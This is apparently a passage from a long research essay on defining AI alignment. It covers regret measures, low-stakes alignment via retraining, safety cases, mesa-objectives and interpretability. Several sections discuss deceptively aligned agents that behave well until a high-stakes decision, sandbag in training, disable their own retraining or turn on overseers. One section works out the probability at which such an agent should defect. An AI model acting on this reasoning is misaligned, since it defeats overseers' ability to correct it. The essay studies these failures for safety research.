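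Hubinger's 2020 definitions took this approach. Under them, a model was perfectly trained if it did as well as possible on the inputs it actually receives. An agent therefore had to follow the optimal policy in the *Markov decision process* it experiences, in deployment as well as training. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and fixed rules for which state and reward follow each action.

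A reader objected that a model only ever receives a finite number of inputs, so it could pass the test by memorising the right answers. For example, a robot in a single dusty room could learn to sweep on the first step and then wait, whatever it sees. It would keep waiting even if someone spilled flour on the fifth step, but nobody does, so it is right on all ten steps. Another reader pointed out that if memorisers are never intent aligned, then no objective is outer aligned. An objective fails the definition of outer alignment if even one optimal model is not intent aligned, and memorising is always one way to be optimal.

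The objection applies to any finite test of behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such tests as filters that show only how an agent behaves in the tested domain.

Hubinger has explained elsewhere that the expected reward should cover the whole underlying process, not just the training data. That deals with the memorising robot if there is some chance of a flour spill, because a robot that ignored spills would have a lower expected reward. It doesn't deal with the dust-scattering robot in the ten rooms, which earns the full base reward and is therefore optimal in the process it experiences.

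The same reader asked which process is the "actual" one, given that the world keeps changing. Hubinger answered that a larger state can absorb the changes. If new tenants make dust fall faster, the state can include whether they have moved in, and the rules for how the state changes stay fixed. This works formally, but a state that includes everything relevant may never occur twice, so the agent's experience is a single path through a process that nobody can observe as a whole. Hubinger was more worried that the original reward function might have no clear value over the whole world. For example, a rule that gives a point for every step that ends with a clean floor becomes unclear if someone lays a carpet over the dust. Hubinger conceded that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

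### Agreement and outcome

Acting optimally in a process means earning the highest total reward, whereas the score A(θ, D(θ)) counts separate actions. The two can differ widely when an action has lasting effects. Suppose a robot jams its brush on the first step and can never sweep again. The floor then stays dusty whatever the robot does, so all its later actions are equally good and none can go against the base objective.

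| Robot, over ten steps | Share of its own inputs on which it acts as the base objective recommends | Steps that end with a clean floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 100% | 10 |
| Dust-scattering, one room | 50% | 5 |
| Dust-scattering, ten rooms | 100% | 10 |
| Clumsy | 90% | 9 |
| Jams its brush | 90% | 0 |

The clumsy robot and the one that jams its brush agree with the base objective equally often. Only the total outcome reflects the nine useless steps that the second robot's first action caused. Neither the agreement rate nor the total outcome identifies the dust-scattering robot in the ten rooms.

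Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, split the total shortfall in a way that shows where it comes from. Let s_t and a_t be the agent's states and actions, r the reward, π* the policy it is compared with, and s*_t the states that π* would have reached. Then, leaving out the averaging over chance,

Σ r(s*_t, π*(s*_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t) = [Σ r(s*_t, π*(s*_t)) − Σ r(s_t, π*(s_t))] + [Σ r(s_t, π*(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)]

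The first bracket is the *state-based* regret, the reward lost by being in worse states. The second is the *action-based* regret, the reward lost by choosing worse actions in the states the agent did reach. An aligned robot that replaced the one with the jammed brush would earn one point on the first step and nothing afterwards, so 9 of the 10 points lost are state-based and 1 is action-based. For the dust-scattering robot in one room, all 5 points are action-based, because a single sweep always cleans up the dust.

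Plaut and colleagues criticise guarantees that compare an agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent itself reaches. In their example, one action leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). An agent that enters Hell would count as successful by that standard, because no action there is better than any other.

### Regret when the world responds

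Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that standard regret has the same problem. It compares a learner's losses with those of the best fixed action on the same data. If the data respond to the learner, this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the learner plays the fixed action but the data still respond to the actions it originally took. *Policy regret* instead compares the learner's losses with those it would have had if it had played the fixed action from the start.

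Policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, the fastest rate possible, while standard regret stays at zero. In the proof, the learner's first action decides the loss in every later round. If that action is wrong, the loss is 1 in each of those rounds whatever the learner does. Standard regret is zero because no other action would have helped in any given round. Every learner must choose a first action, so none can guarantee a small policy regret against every such environment.

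A learner can even lower its standard regret by making things worse. If some action always triggers the maximum loss in the next round, repeating it keeps regret constant, because every alternative looks just as bad. Arora and colleagues describe this as "learning how to make its competitors look bad". An alignment test has the same weakness if it asks only whether an aligned agent would have done better from where the tested agent now stands. An agent could pass by ruining its surroundings so badly that nobody could do better. (Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures of models uses standard regret.)

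*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that in some environments a learner with low standard regret must have high policy regret, and vice versa.

Policy regret is manageable when the effects of past actions wear off, as they do with dust on a floor but not with a jammed brush. Suppose the loss depends only on the learner's last m actions. Arora and colleagues take any learner with low standard regret and make it repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds. The effects of earlier actions wear off within each block, and the rest of the block shows what the current action leads to. If standard regret grows as √T, policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) reduces this growth to about √T, even though the learner sees only part of the state and plays against an opponent that adapts to its recent policies.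 The proof requires the opponent to respond smoothly to small changes of policy, and the observations to reveal enough about the hidden state. Another result covers opponents whose memory fades quickly but never disappears completely.

### Answers the model writes itself

Evaluators of language models face a version of this choice. Many alignment datasets contain prompts with ready-made answers, and testers check which answer a model prefers. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) calls this *off-policy* evaluation. In *on-policy* evaluation, the model writes its own answers. Razeghi argues that principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" often conflict or leave a case open, so the model has to decide whether to answer, refuse or ask a question. Testers can see those decisions only when the model writes its own answers.

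Let P(x) be the frequency of prompt x, π_θ(y | x) the probability that the model writes answer y, and q(y | x) the frequency of y in the dataset. The two tests use the distributions

P_θ(x, y) = P(x) π_θ(y | x) and Q(x, y) = P(x) q(y | x)

If ℓ is a misalignment loss between 0 and L, the average losses differ by at most

2L · TV(P_θ, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. (The factor 2 is unnecessary for a loss that is never negative.)

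Suppose the dataset's answers to vague medical questions are half cautious advice and half refusals, while the model gives cautious advice 40% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and guesses confidently 30% of the time. If only the guesses count as misaligned, each with a loss of 1, the off-policy loss is 0 and the on-policy loss is 0.3. The total variation distance is also 0.3, so the gap between the losses is as large as that distance allows.

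Razeghi's formulas use the same P(x) in both distributions, so the model's answers can vary but the prompts stay fixed. By this definition, showing the cleaning robot a reference robot's floors and watching what it does would count as on-policy evaluation, even though the cleaning robot had no influence on those floors. If x is a user's opening message and y is the whole conversation that follows, the formula covers the model's effect on later turns, but not its effect on which users come back the next day or what they ask for. Scoring an agent on everything it encounters requires replacing P(x) with a distribution that depends on θ. The fixed dataset then differs from deployment in its prompts as well as its answers.

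### Low-stakes alignment

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed handling this dependence by continually retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces, so that its developer doesn't have to predict them. The system may behave badly for a while after its inputs change, but this does little harm if no small set of decisions matters much. Christiano called the problem under this assumption *low-stakes alignment*.

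The formal version supposes that a system receives inputs x_1, …, x_T and produces outputs y_1, …, y_T. It uses three quantities:

- U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step.
- ρ is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for two outputs y and y′, so it limits the damage that one decision can do.
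- k is the delay before retraining takes effect. The developer can train on everything up to step t before the system decides at step t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O(…) means "at most some constant times".

U_t includes all the later consequences of an output, so it accounts for the states the agent brings about. For the dust-scattering robot in one room, U_1(sweep) is 10 points, since an aligned robot would then keep the floor clean. Scattering dust on the second step loses one point, because an aligned robot would sweep it up on the third. So U_2(scatter) is 9, and ρ is 1. If the robot can also jam its brush, U_1(jam) is 0 and ρ is 10, the largest possible loss.

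Now let y*_t be the output an aligned model would give at step t. Giving y_t and then behaving well from the next step on is the same as reaching step t + 1 and giving y*_{t+1}, so U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). The total shortfall therefore breaks up into one term per decision:

U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T) = Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

The robot loses a point on each of its five scatterings, so the total falls from 10 to 5. The formula expresses the loss over a whole history as a sum of losses from single decisions, each at most ρ. Retraining then has to keep that sum small.

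### Why retraining can handle any shift

The argument relies on a standard result about gradient descent. Take k = 1, and let θ_t be the model at step t, w a fixed aligned model, and g_t the slope at θ_t of the loss for that step. After an update of size η,

‖θ_{t+1} − w‖² = ‖θ_t − w‖² − 2η g_t·(θ_t − w) + η²‖g_t‖²

If the loss is convex, the loss of θ_t exceeds that of w by at most g_t·(θ_t − w). A step on which the model does much worse than w therefore also moves it closer to w, apart from the small last term, and it can only get closer so many times. If B is the starting distance from w and G the steepest slope, adding up all the steps gives

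total excess loss ≤ B²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With η = B/(G√T), the right-hand side is BG√T. Since G is proportional to the largest possible loss from a decision, this has the form ρ√T.

The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. They can follow a fixed distribution, change with the seasons, or depend on everything the model has done so far, so the proof covers auto-induced shift without modification. But the loss has to be the one based on U_t. If the loss counted only immediate reward, the same proof would bound standard regret, and the robot with the jammed brush would pass the test.

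The most that T decisions could cost is ρT, and the bound is a fraction k/√T of that, up to the constant.

| Decisions | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100% | no limit |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | no limit |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

The total keeps growing even as the share shrinks. With k = 100, the bound allows the full cost of 100,000 bad decisions in the first million and of a million bad decisions in the first hundred million, so ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake. The delay k is also measured in decisions rather than days. If a thousand copies of a system each decide once a minute, they make 1.44 million decisions between nightly updates. With k that large, the bound on the share would take about 400,000 years to fall to 10%. Real retraining would surely do better than this worst case, but the formula doesn't guarantee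 it.

A hidden fault counts very differently under this approach than in a test on fixed inputs. Once the dusty rooms run out, the dust-scattering robot loses a point every two steps. If the company retrains it 100 steps later and the training works, the robot will have lost about 50 points because of the fault.

### What the argument takes for granted

The definitions use the aligned model, both in U_t, which assumes aligned behaviour at every later step, and in the final comparison. The bound therefore measures distance from alignment without defining alignment. This is not a problem for the cleaning robot, because the base objective determines what an aligned robot does. For a system that should do what people want, "aligned" has to be defined some other way, for example in terms of optimal policies.

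The proof also needs convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano argued that a similar result should hold anyway. If gradient descent fails to find the best model, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, and the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This requires that the aligned model not be much harder to find than an unaligned one, which any workable alignment method would have to show anyway. Christiano thought the experiments up to 2021 broadly fit his argument. The argument is plausible, but it gives no number that a developer could rely on.

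Exact values of U_t can't be known either, since some decisions show their effects only years later. Christiano settled for a model that does as well as an aligned one by the best available judgement. Low-stakes decisions can still be risky in aggregate, because the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes if people can't understand what a system is doing.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows what it would take to use the argument in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company resets the data centre after each job of perhaps 12 hours. Two AI systems debate whether each of the agent's actions is right, and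 a simulated human judge decides the winner. The company retrains the agent on the results every k steps.

The judging will sometimes be wrong. If a fully trained agent still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The new term grows as fast as the number of decisions, so the share of the possible damage never falls below about ε′. With ε′ = 1%, k = 100 and a hundred million decisions, the share is about 2%. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as it could, rather than being random, and ask whether the agent can make enough of them in one job to sabotage the research. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate makes about 10 bad ones, which is tolerable only if sabotage needs many more. Retraining could weaken this calculation by making the agent more capable, so that fewer bad actions are enough. The case also needs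 evidence that the agent isn't holding back good strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence. Buhl and colleagues judge that the case as a whole isn't strong with the techniques of 2025.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that receives feedback from possibly untrustworthy sources and checks a random sample of it. In simulation, checking about one interaction in 20 was enough for the learner to identify which sources to trust, but checking fewer than one in 100 was not. Even with these checks, the regret contains a term that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, if the trusted sources are slightly biased. The guarantee also does not cover an adversary who corrupts the checks.

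### Irreversible actions and control over retraining

The argument fails if even one action is irreversible, because ρ is then as large as everything at stake. For example, continued training could not help Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent once it had cut down the last tree and no new ones could grow.

An agent could avoid such mistakes by asking someone first. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general a learner must either keep asking a mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) turn this into a method. The agent measures how far its current situation is from those in which the mentor has already advised the action it plans to take. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks and does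 what the mentor would do. Otherwise it acts on its own. It also asks at random now and then to keep learning.

They prove that both the number of questions and the total shortfall against the mentor, including the state-based part, grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. If n numbers describe a situation, both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is only slightly slower than T when n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after a million steps is about 3% of the maximum for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. Reaching 10% for n = 10 takes 10²² steps. The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which remains an open problem.

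An agent that can interfere with its own retraining also defeats the argument, since k has no upper limit once the updates stop. Christiano's assumption rules this out by requiring that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case may need separate evidence that the agent won't disable the online training. A deceptively aligned agent of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe could leave the online training running, behave well on every low-stakes decision so that retraining found nothing to correct, and wait for a high-stakes decision. Until then, it would get a perfect score when tested on its own inputs.

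Another approach limits the damage during deployment without any retraining of the agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let an agent propose actions, each with a score U(s, a), and have several weaker overseers rate them. Their method picks the action with the highest

U(s, a) − λ_t Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a_0)|

where q_i is the rating by overseer i and a_0 is a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. The penalty grows with the difference between an action's ratings and those of the fallback. After each action the method observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates the weight of the penalty:

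λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes that the operators will accept. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that

average loss = α + (λ_final − λ_start)/(ηT)

This holds exactly for any sequence of states, including states the agent caused, and the proof does not assume convexity or an aligned model. If a high enough λ always makes the agent choose the fallback, and the fallback is safe, then λ cannot rise much beyond that point, and the last term shrinks to zero. Suppose λ starts at 0, the agent always takes the fallback when λ is above 5, η is 0.1 and α is 5%. After 10,000 steps, the average loss is at most about 5.5%.

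Overman and Bayati tested the method on modified software-repair tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and on text-based games that record ethical violations. In both, the rate of violations came close to the target. The guarantee depends on someone seeing each loss and on every state having a safe fallback, which a car that is already skidding may not have. A catastrophe also counts as at most one bad outcome among thousands. The calculation doesn't include the agent's objective, so a badly misaligned agent restrained by overseers can have the same average loss as a well-meaning one that makes occasional mistakes.

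## Defining alignment by the objective itself

An average loss, like any score on an agent's own inputs, measures only what happened. Another definition of alignment applies the word to the objective itself. The dust-scattering robot then has a misaligned objective even while it sweeps ten dusty rooms, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The clean floor in the single room only reveals a misalignment that was already there.

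### The best policy for the mesa-objective

Under Hubinger's 2020 definitions, a mesa-optimizer is *inner aligned* if the policy that best serves its mesa-objective is "impact aligned" with the base objective. Hubinger calls an agent impact aligned with people if it takes no actions that they would judge to be bad or dangerous. Impact alignment with a base objective presumably means taking no actions that are bad or dangerous by the standard of that objective. The trained agent's own behaviour doesn't affect whether it counts as inner aligned, because the definition assesses the policy of an imaginary agent that pursues the same mesa-objective without mistakes.

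Hubinger gives no formula, but a comparison of base scores comes close. Let M be an environment, meaning its states, the available actions, the rules for what follows each action and the length of the run. Let V_base(π; M) and V_mesa(π; M) be the total scores of policy π by the two objectives. Then

π_mesa = arg max_π V_mesa(π; M)

shortfall(M) = max_π V_base(π; M) − V_base(π_mesa; M)

The mesa-objective is aligned in M if the shortfall is at most some tolerance. The shortfall is the regret that the minimax method measures in each level, except that here it is the regret of an ideal agent instead of a trained one. Neither formula contains the deployment distribution D(θ), and the parameters θ matter only through the mesa-objective they encode.

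In a building with one dusty room, the best policy for the robot's mesa-objective earns a base score of 5 out of a possible 10. With ten dusty rooms, it earns all 10. Whether the mesa-objective counts as aligned therefore depends on the number of dusty rooms and the length of the run. With N dusty rooms and T steps, where T is larger than N, the robot sweeps every room once and then falls one point further behind the maximum on every second step, so adding rooms delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The shortfall is (T − N)/2 to within a point. In the ten-room building, it is 5 after 20 steps and 45 after 100.

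A trained agent's alignment, defined this way, doesn't depend on the inputs it happens to cause. The clumsy robot looked worse than the dust-scattering one when each faced its own inputs in the ten rooms. By this definition, the clumsy robot's shortfall is zero in every building, because its mesa-objective is the base objective and its clumsiness doesn't count. The same is true of a robot with the right objective that jams its brush by accident. Hubinger classes such failures separately, as failures of *capability robustness*, which an agent has if it performs well on its own objective outside the training distribution.

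The ideal agent still influences its own inputs. For example, if the objective rewards sweeping dusty floors, the best policy makes floors dusty. This does not harm the definition, because the two base scores are totals from the start of the run, each in the world that its own policy brings about. An objective therefore cannot look good by leading to a ruined state in which nothing better is possible. Policy regret avoids this problem in the same way.

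One gap in the wording is that "the optimal policy" may not be unique. For example, the robot that wants to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence cannot change that total by anything it does. Every policy is then optimal for it, from careful cleaning to wrecking the building. A sensible repair is to judge the objective by the worst of its optimal policies:

min V_base(π; M) over all π that maximise V_mesa(π; M)

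By this rule the robot fails, as it should.

### How powerful the ideal agent is

The formulas also don't specify which policies the maximum covers. A reader of the 2020 definitions gave the example of a robot whose objective is to beat a person at chess. A weak robot only makes good chess moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug the person's tea. The objective is harmless if the only actions in M are moves on a board, but it fails badly if M includes everything a very capable machine could do in the room.

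Limiting M to what the tested agent can do brings θ back in, because the agent's abilities depend on θ. Unlike when engineers score the agent on its own inputs, its actions don't determine the test, but the verdict may no longer hold when the agent becomes more capable. Allowing every physically possible action removes this dependence but sets a standard that hardly any objective would meet. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers the similar standard of building systems whose values people would be happy to see optimized arbitrarily hard. He thinks this is the wrong standard to focus on, and starts instead from goals such as avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI systems. For a cleaning robot, it seems reasonable to base M on the abilities the robot will have in service, with some margin, and to repeat the assessment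 after every upgrade.

A *robustly* aligned objective would need a small shortfall in every environment M in some set, which engineers also have to choose. They can fix this set without regard to the agent, provided that each M is large enough. If the robot can open the front door, for example, M has to include the street. Otherwise, the robot's actions will again determine which environment it faces.

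### Whether distribution shift explains the failure

If the objective was faulty from the start, how much do the new inputs matter? Daniel Dewey's *My understanding of the alignment problem* divides the ways training can produce harmful models into two. In *evaluation breakdown*, a model behaves badly during training and the evaluators can't tell. In *high-level distribution shift*, the basic workings of the world stay the same but the broader situation changes, and a model can stay competent while its behaviour becomes very different from what its designers intended. For example, it might start committing fraud once it can get away with it, or go on maximising a company's profit during a national emergency.

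Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this misses the core worry. Ngo imagined a model that stays in one environment and becomes more intelligent during training, until it realises that turning on its overseers is an option. Ngo's other example was humanity. The skills and goals that make people dangerous to other species developed in the ancestral environment, and people then used them to change their environments. The shift, Ngo wrote, was "downstream of the underlying problem". Ngo also argued that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept of distribution shift doesn't narrow anything down.

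Dewey replied that both cases fit the scheme. In Ngo's first case, either the evaluators can't recognise the new behaviour as harmful, or training never included the situations in which it appears. An earlier version's good behaviour in those situations doesn't guarantee the same from a later one, and relying on it would be sloppy training. In the human case, the distribution clearly shifted, and someone supervising evolution might have kept people in a sandbox or checked beforehand how they would treat animals elsewhere. Dewey conceded that other training methods might produce failures of neither kind, such as bad fixed points when a model learns from its own amplified judgements.

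Ngo answered that by this usage any catastrophe counts as a distribution shift, since the agent caused none in training, and compared this to warning that some people now live outside the places where humans evolved. That is true, but the danger comes from human cognition, not from the move.

Ngo better explains why one agent fails where another doesn't. Suppose an aligned robot and the dust-scattering robot each sweep the single room and then see a clean floor, which never appeared in training. Only the second robot scatters dust on it. Both received the same unfamiliar input, so the difference must lie in the robots. But Dewey's description is more useful to an engineer who has one trained robot and doesn't know its objective, because it suggests testing the robot on a clean floor. Ngo and Dewey disagree more about what to call the cause than about what any agent would do.

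In an online exchange, David Krueger, the first author of the 2020 paper on auto-induced shift, described an agent that turns on its overseers during training. The agent's action certainly brings about a distribution shift, but the agent itself causes it, and the developers never decided to deploy anything. The other participant held that if an agent turns on its overseers in deployment and not in training, the cause is a shift from a situation in which it can't succeed to one in which it can. In Krueger's case, the only changes before the agent acts are that it becomes smarter and, perhaps, that it has covertly influenced its surroundings a little.

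The idea of a shift in opportunity can be made exact enough to see where the two differ. Let o(θ, x) be 1 if harmful behaviour on input x would succeed for the agent with parameters θ, and 0 otherwise. The share of inputs that offer an opportunity is

Σ_x P(x) o(θ, x)

Suppose an AI bookkeeper handles a thousand kinds of account equally often, and could get a false entry past the auditors in two of them. After more training it understands the accounts better and could do so in 40. The share of cases where it could succeed has risen from 0.2% to 4% because θ changed, while P stayed the same, so calling this a distribution shift stretches the term. Krueger's order of events also implies that developers who plan to look for misalignment just before deployment may look too late.

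*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) classifies inputs by the opportunity they give the AI. A "dangerous input" is a context in which successful rogue behaviour is a genuine option. Carlsmith's plan is first to make sure the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and the hard part is getting its good behaviour to carry over to dangerous ones. By the formula above, whether an input is dangerous depends partly on the agent, so the boundary between safe and dangerous inputs moves as the agent learns.

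### What the 2019 paper concludes about shift

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues agree with Ngo about the cause, at least for deceptively aligned agents. They attribute the problem to the failure to align the agent, not the shift that reveals it. Developers could correct that failure or try to prevent any shift, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that prevention is feasible. A system that never encounters anything new cannot solve new problems, which is usually what people want it for. Some shifts are also very hard to remove. For instance, a system that keeps memories reaches a new distribution just by running longer than it did in training.

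Nor does an agent need to notice a shift in order to fail. Hubinger and colleagues return to their agent that wants to reach corner B in as many of five runs as possible, and that its developers will correct if it goes to B in either of the first two. Now suppose the agent can't tell which run it is in, so that all it can choose is a probability p of going to B each time. The expected number of runs that end at B is

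p + (1 − p)p + 3p(1 − p)²

The first two terms cover the cases where the developers correct the agent after one visit, and the last covers three later runs without correction. The total is 0 if the agent never goes to B and 1 if it always does. It is highest, at about 1.13, when p is 5/9. (Hubinger and colleagues give 0.61, but their stated rules lead to about 0.56.) So an agent with this objective would sometimes go to B even if it couldn't tell training from deployment.

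Continued retraining doesn't change this much. It may make such an agent hold back for longer without changing its objective. An early failure that does little damage would be more useful because it would warn the developers.

### Inferring the objective from behaviour

A definition of alignment in terms of the mesa-objective is only as useful as the methods for identifying that objective. The obvious evidence is the agent's behaviour, but behaviour depends on the distribution of inputs, so judging alignment from it depends on that distribution again.

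Suppose an observer watches the robot sweep ten dusty floors in ten steps. At least three objectives fit what the observer saw perfectly, but they have different consequences in the single room.

| The robot earns a point for | Its best policy in one room | Base score over ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step that ends with a clean floor | Sweep, then keep the floor clean | 10 |
| Every sweep of a dusty floor | Sweep, scatter, sweep again | 5 |
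| Every sweep, whether or not the floor is dusty | Sweep the same floor ten times | 10 |

The last objective is wrong but harmless here, apart from wear on the brush. The record does not distinguish between the three objectives, because the robot's own objective kept it from encountering a clean floor. Although the definition no longer refers to D(θ), the evidence still comes from it.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long known that behaviour generally doesn't determine a unique reward function. Hubinger's 2020 definitions appeal to *perfect* inverse reinforcement learning in the limit of infinite data. One reader asked which distribution the infinite data come from. The answer matters for the robot because a million runs of ten steps in the ten-room building contain ten million dusty floors and no clean ones. Another reader found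 it far from clear what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would be.

Mistakes also make the objective ambiguous. If the clumsy robot knocks dust onto the floor on its last step, an observer could conclude that its objective was a clean floor and it slipped, or that its objective was a clean floor for nine steps and a dusty one on the tenth. Hubinger intends the optimal policy to represent what the agent would do if it never made mistakes, but the observer has to decide which actions were mistakes before inferring the objective. An observer who assumes that every action is deliberate will infer an objective for which the clumsy robot's behavior is optimal.

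Varying the environment helps to identify an agent's objective. Hubinger and colleagues mention a proposal by Amin and Singh to narrow down the possible reward functions by choosing environments one at a time, each based on what the earlier ones left unresolved. For the robot, one clean floor is enough to distinguish the harmful objective from the other two. A reference distribution provides the same test, but here the clean floor is an experiment to learn the objective, so engineers don't have to argue that it is typical of anything. They still have to think of the experiment, and a deceptively aligned agent could act as the base objective recommends whenever it recognises that it is in one.

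### Networks without an explicit objective

Many networks may have no mesa-objective. Hubinger said that humans are probably mesa-optimizers, though not central examples, and that a collection of rules of thumb probably isn't one unless the rules guide some process of planning. Others doubt that even humans qualify, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes a function that people then try to maximise.

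A network can also fail as an agent with a mistaken objective would, without doing any search. In mazes with keys and chests, a small network may simply learn to head for the nearest key. It collects keys it doesn't need, but it doesn't compare plans by how many keys they yield.

Hubinger calls an agent *objective robust* if the policy that best serves its behavioural objective is impact aligned with the base objective. Inner alignment implies objective robustness, but a network can be objective robust without being a mesa-optimizer. The broader term covers every network, though it relies on the behavioural objective, which is ambiguous in all the ways described above. In the discussion of *formal inner alignment prospectus*, one commenter suggested defining inner alignment without reference to mesa-optimizers. The commenter liked dividing problems into those of a poor objective and those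 of a poor search, but conceded that this wouldn't group the problems that people had been trying to group.

Hubinger and colleagues assumed in 2019 that internal search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They called the assumption reasonable but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it isn't sufficient, a network that searches might still rank its options by different standards in different situations. There would then be no single V_mesa to use in the formula for the shortfall.

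### Reading the objective from the network

If a network represents an objective, that objective is a fact about its internals, so engineers could in principle read it there without waiting for an input that reveals it in the network's behavior. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues hoped for methods that would show whether a system is optimizing and what for. They also noted that formal verification was difficult because nobody had a formal specification of optimization to check a network against.

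Progress since then has gone in a different direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to pursue a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitoring a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as more of its thinking happens outside the text. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

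In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems directly.

A newer kind of tool translates a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy, AV, describes an activation h (a list of numbers from inside the model) in words. The other, AR, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between h and AR(AV(h)), so a description scores well only if it retains the information AR needs.

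In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In a benchmark where automated investigators have to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. However, training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

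Results like these are encouraging for detecting bad objectives, but they are still some way from a method for certifying good ones. Lindsey reports that methods for inspecting internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), expects interpretability to be able to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

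Reading activations also brings back the dependence on which inputs arrive, because an activation is a network's response to a particular input. While the robot works through its ten rooms, it may never form the activation that would show what it intends to do with a clean floor. Engineers can show it a clean floor, as they can in a behavioural test, and they may learn more from each input than they would from its action alone. To learn its objective without choosing any inputs, they would have to work it out from the parameters, which is closer to the full reverse-engineering that both teams have moved away from.

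### Judging agents only by behaviour

Some researchers conclude that alignment should not be defined by internal objectives. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, but whose designer also wanted it to follow the law. If the agent has no opportunity to break the law, it may act exactly as the designer intended. Calling it misaligned then requires a claim about its true internal goal, which nobody can observe directly and which may not even be a coherent concept. Plaut argues that people ultimately care about what the agent does, so a wrong goal matters only because it predicts bad behaviour later.

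On a purely behavioural definition, an agent that acts aligned in a situation is aligned in that situation, and the question is whether it will also act aligned in others. Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised work as a critical distribution shift. The behavioural definition applies Dewey's side of the argument with Ngo to the definition of alignment. It has the advantage that every claim can be tested by experiment.

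Much of the disagreement goes away if a goal is treated as a means of prediction. An engineer who knows that the robot earns a point for every sweep of a dusty floor can work out what it will do in any number of rooms, but one who knows only that it swept ten dusty floors correctly can't predict what it will do on a clean one. Plaut grants that goals are useful in this way, and sees a significant difference between an agent that tries to be safe and fails and one that isn't trying. The remaining dispute is about agents that never meet a situation that would reveal a bad objective. On the behavioural view, there is nothing wrong with a robot that would scatter dust on a clean floor but only ever works on dusty ones. On the other view, the robot has a bad objective and has been lucky so far, and its owners should want to know this before they move it.

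A behavioural approach also has to recognise unfamiliar situations, and Plaut's own experiments show that this is difficult. In the game where an agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, Plaut and others let the agent hand over control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs were no better at deciding when to hand over than choosing levels at random. Such detectors usually look for more obvious changes than a coin in a new place.

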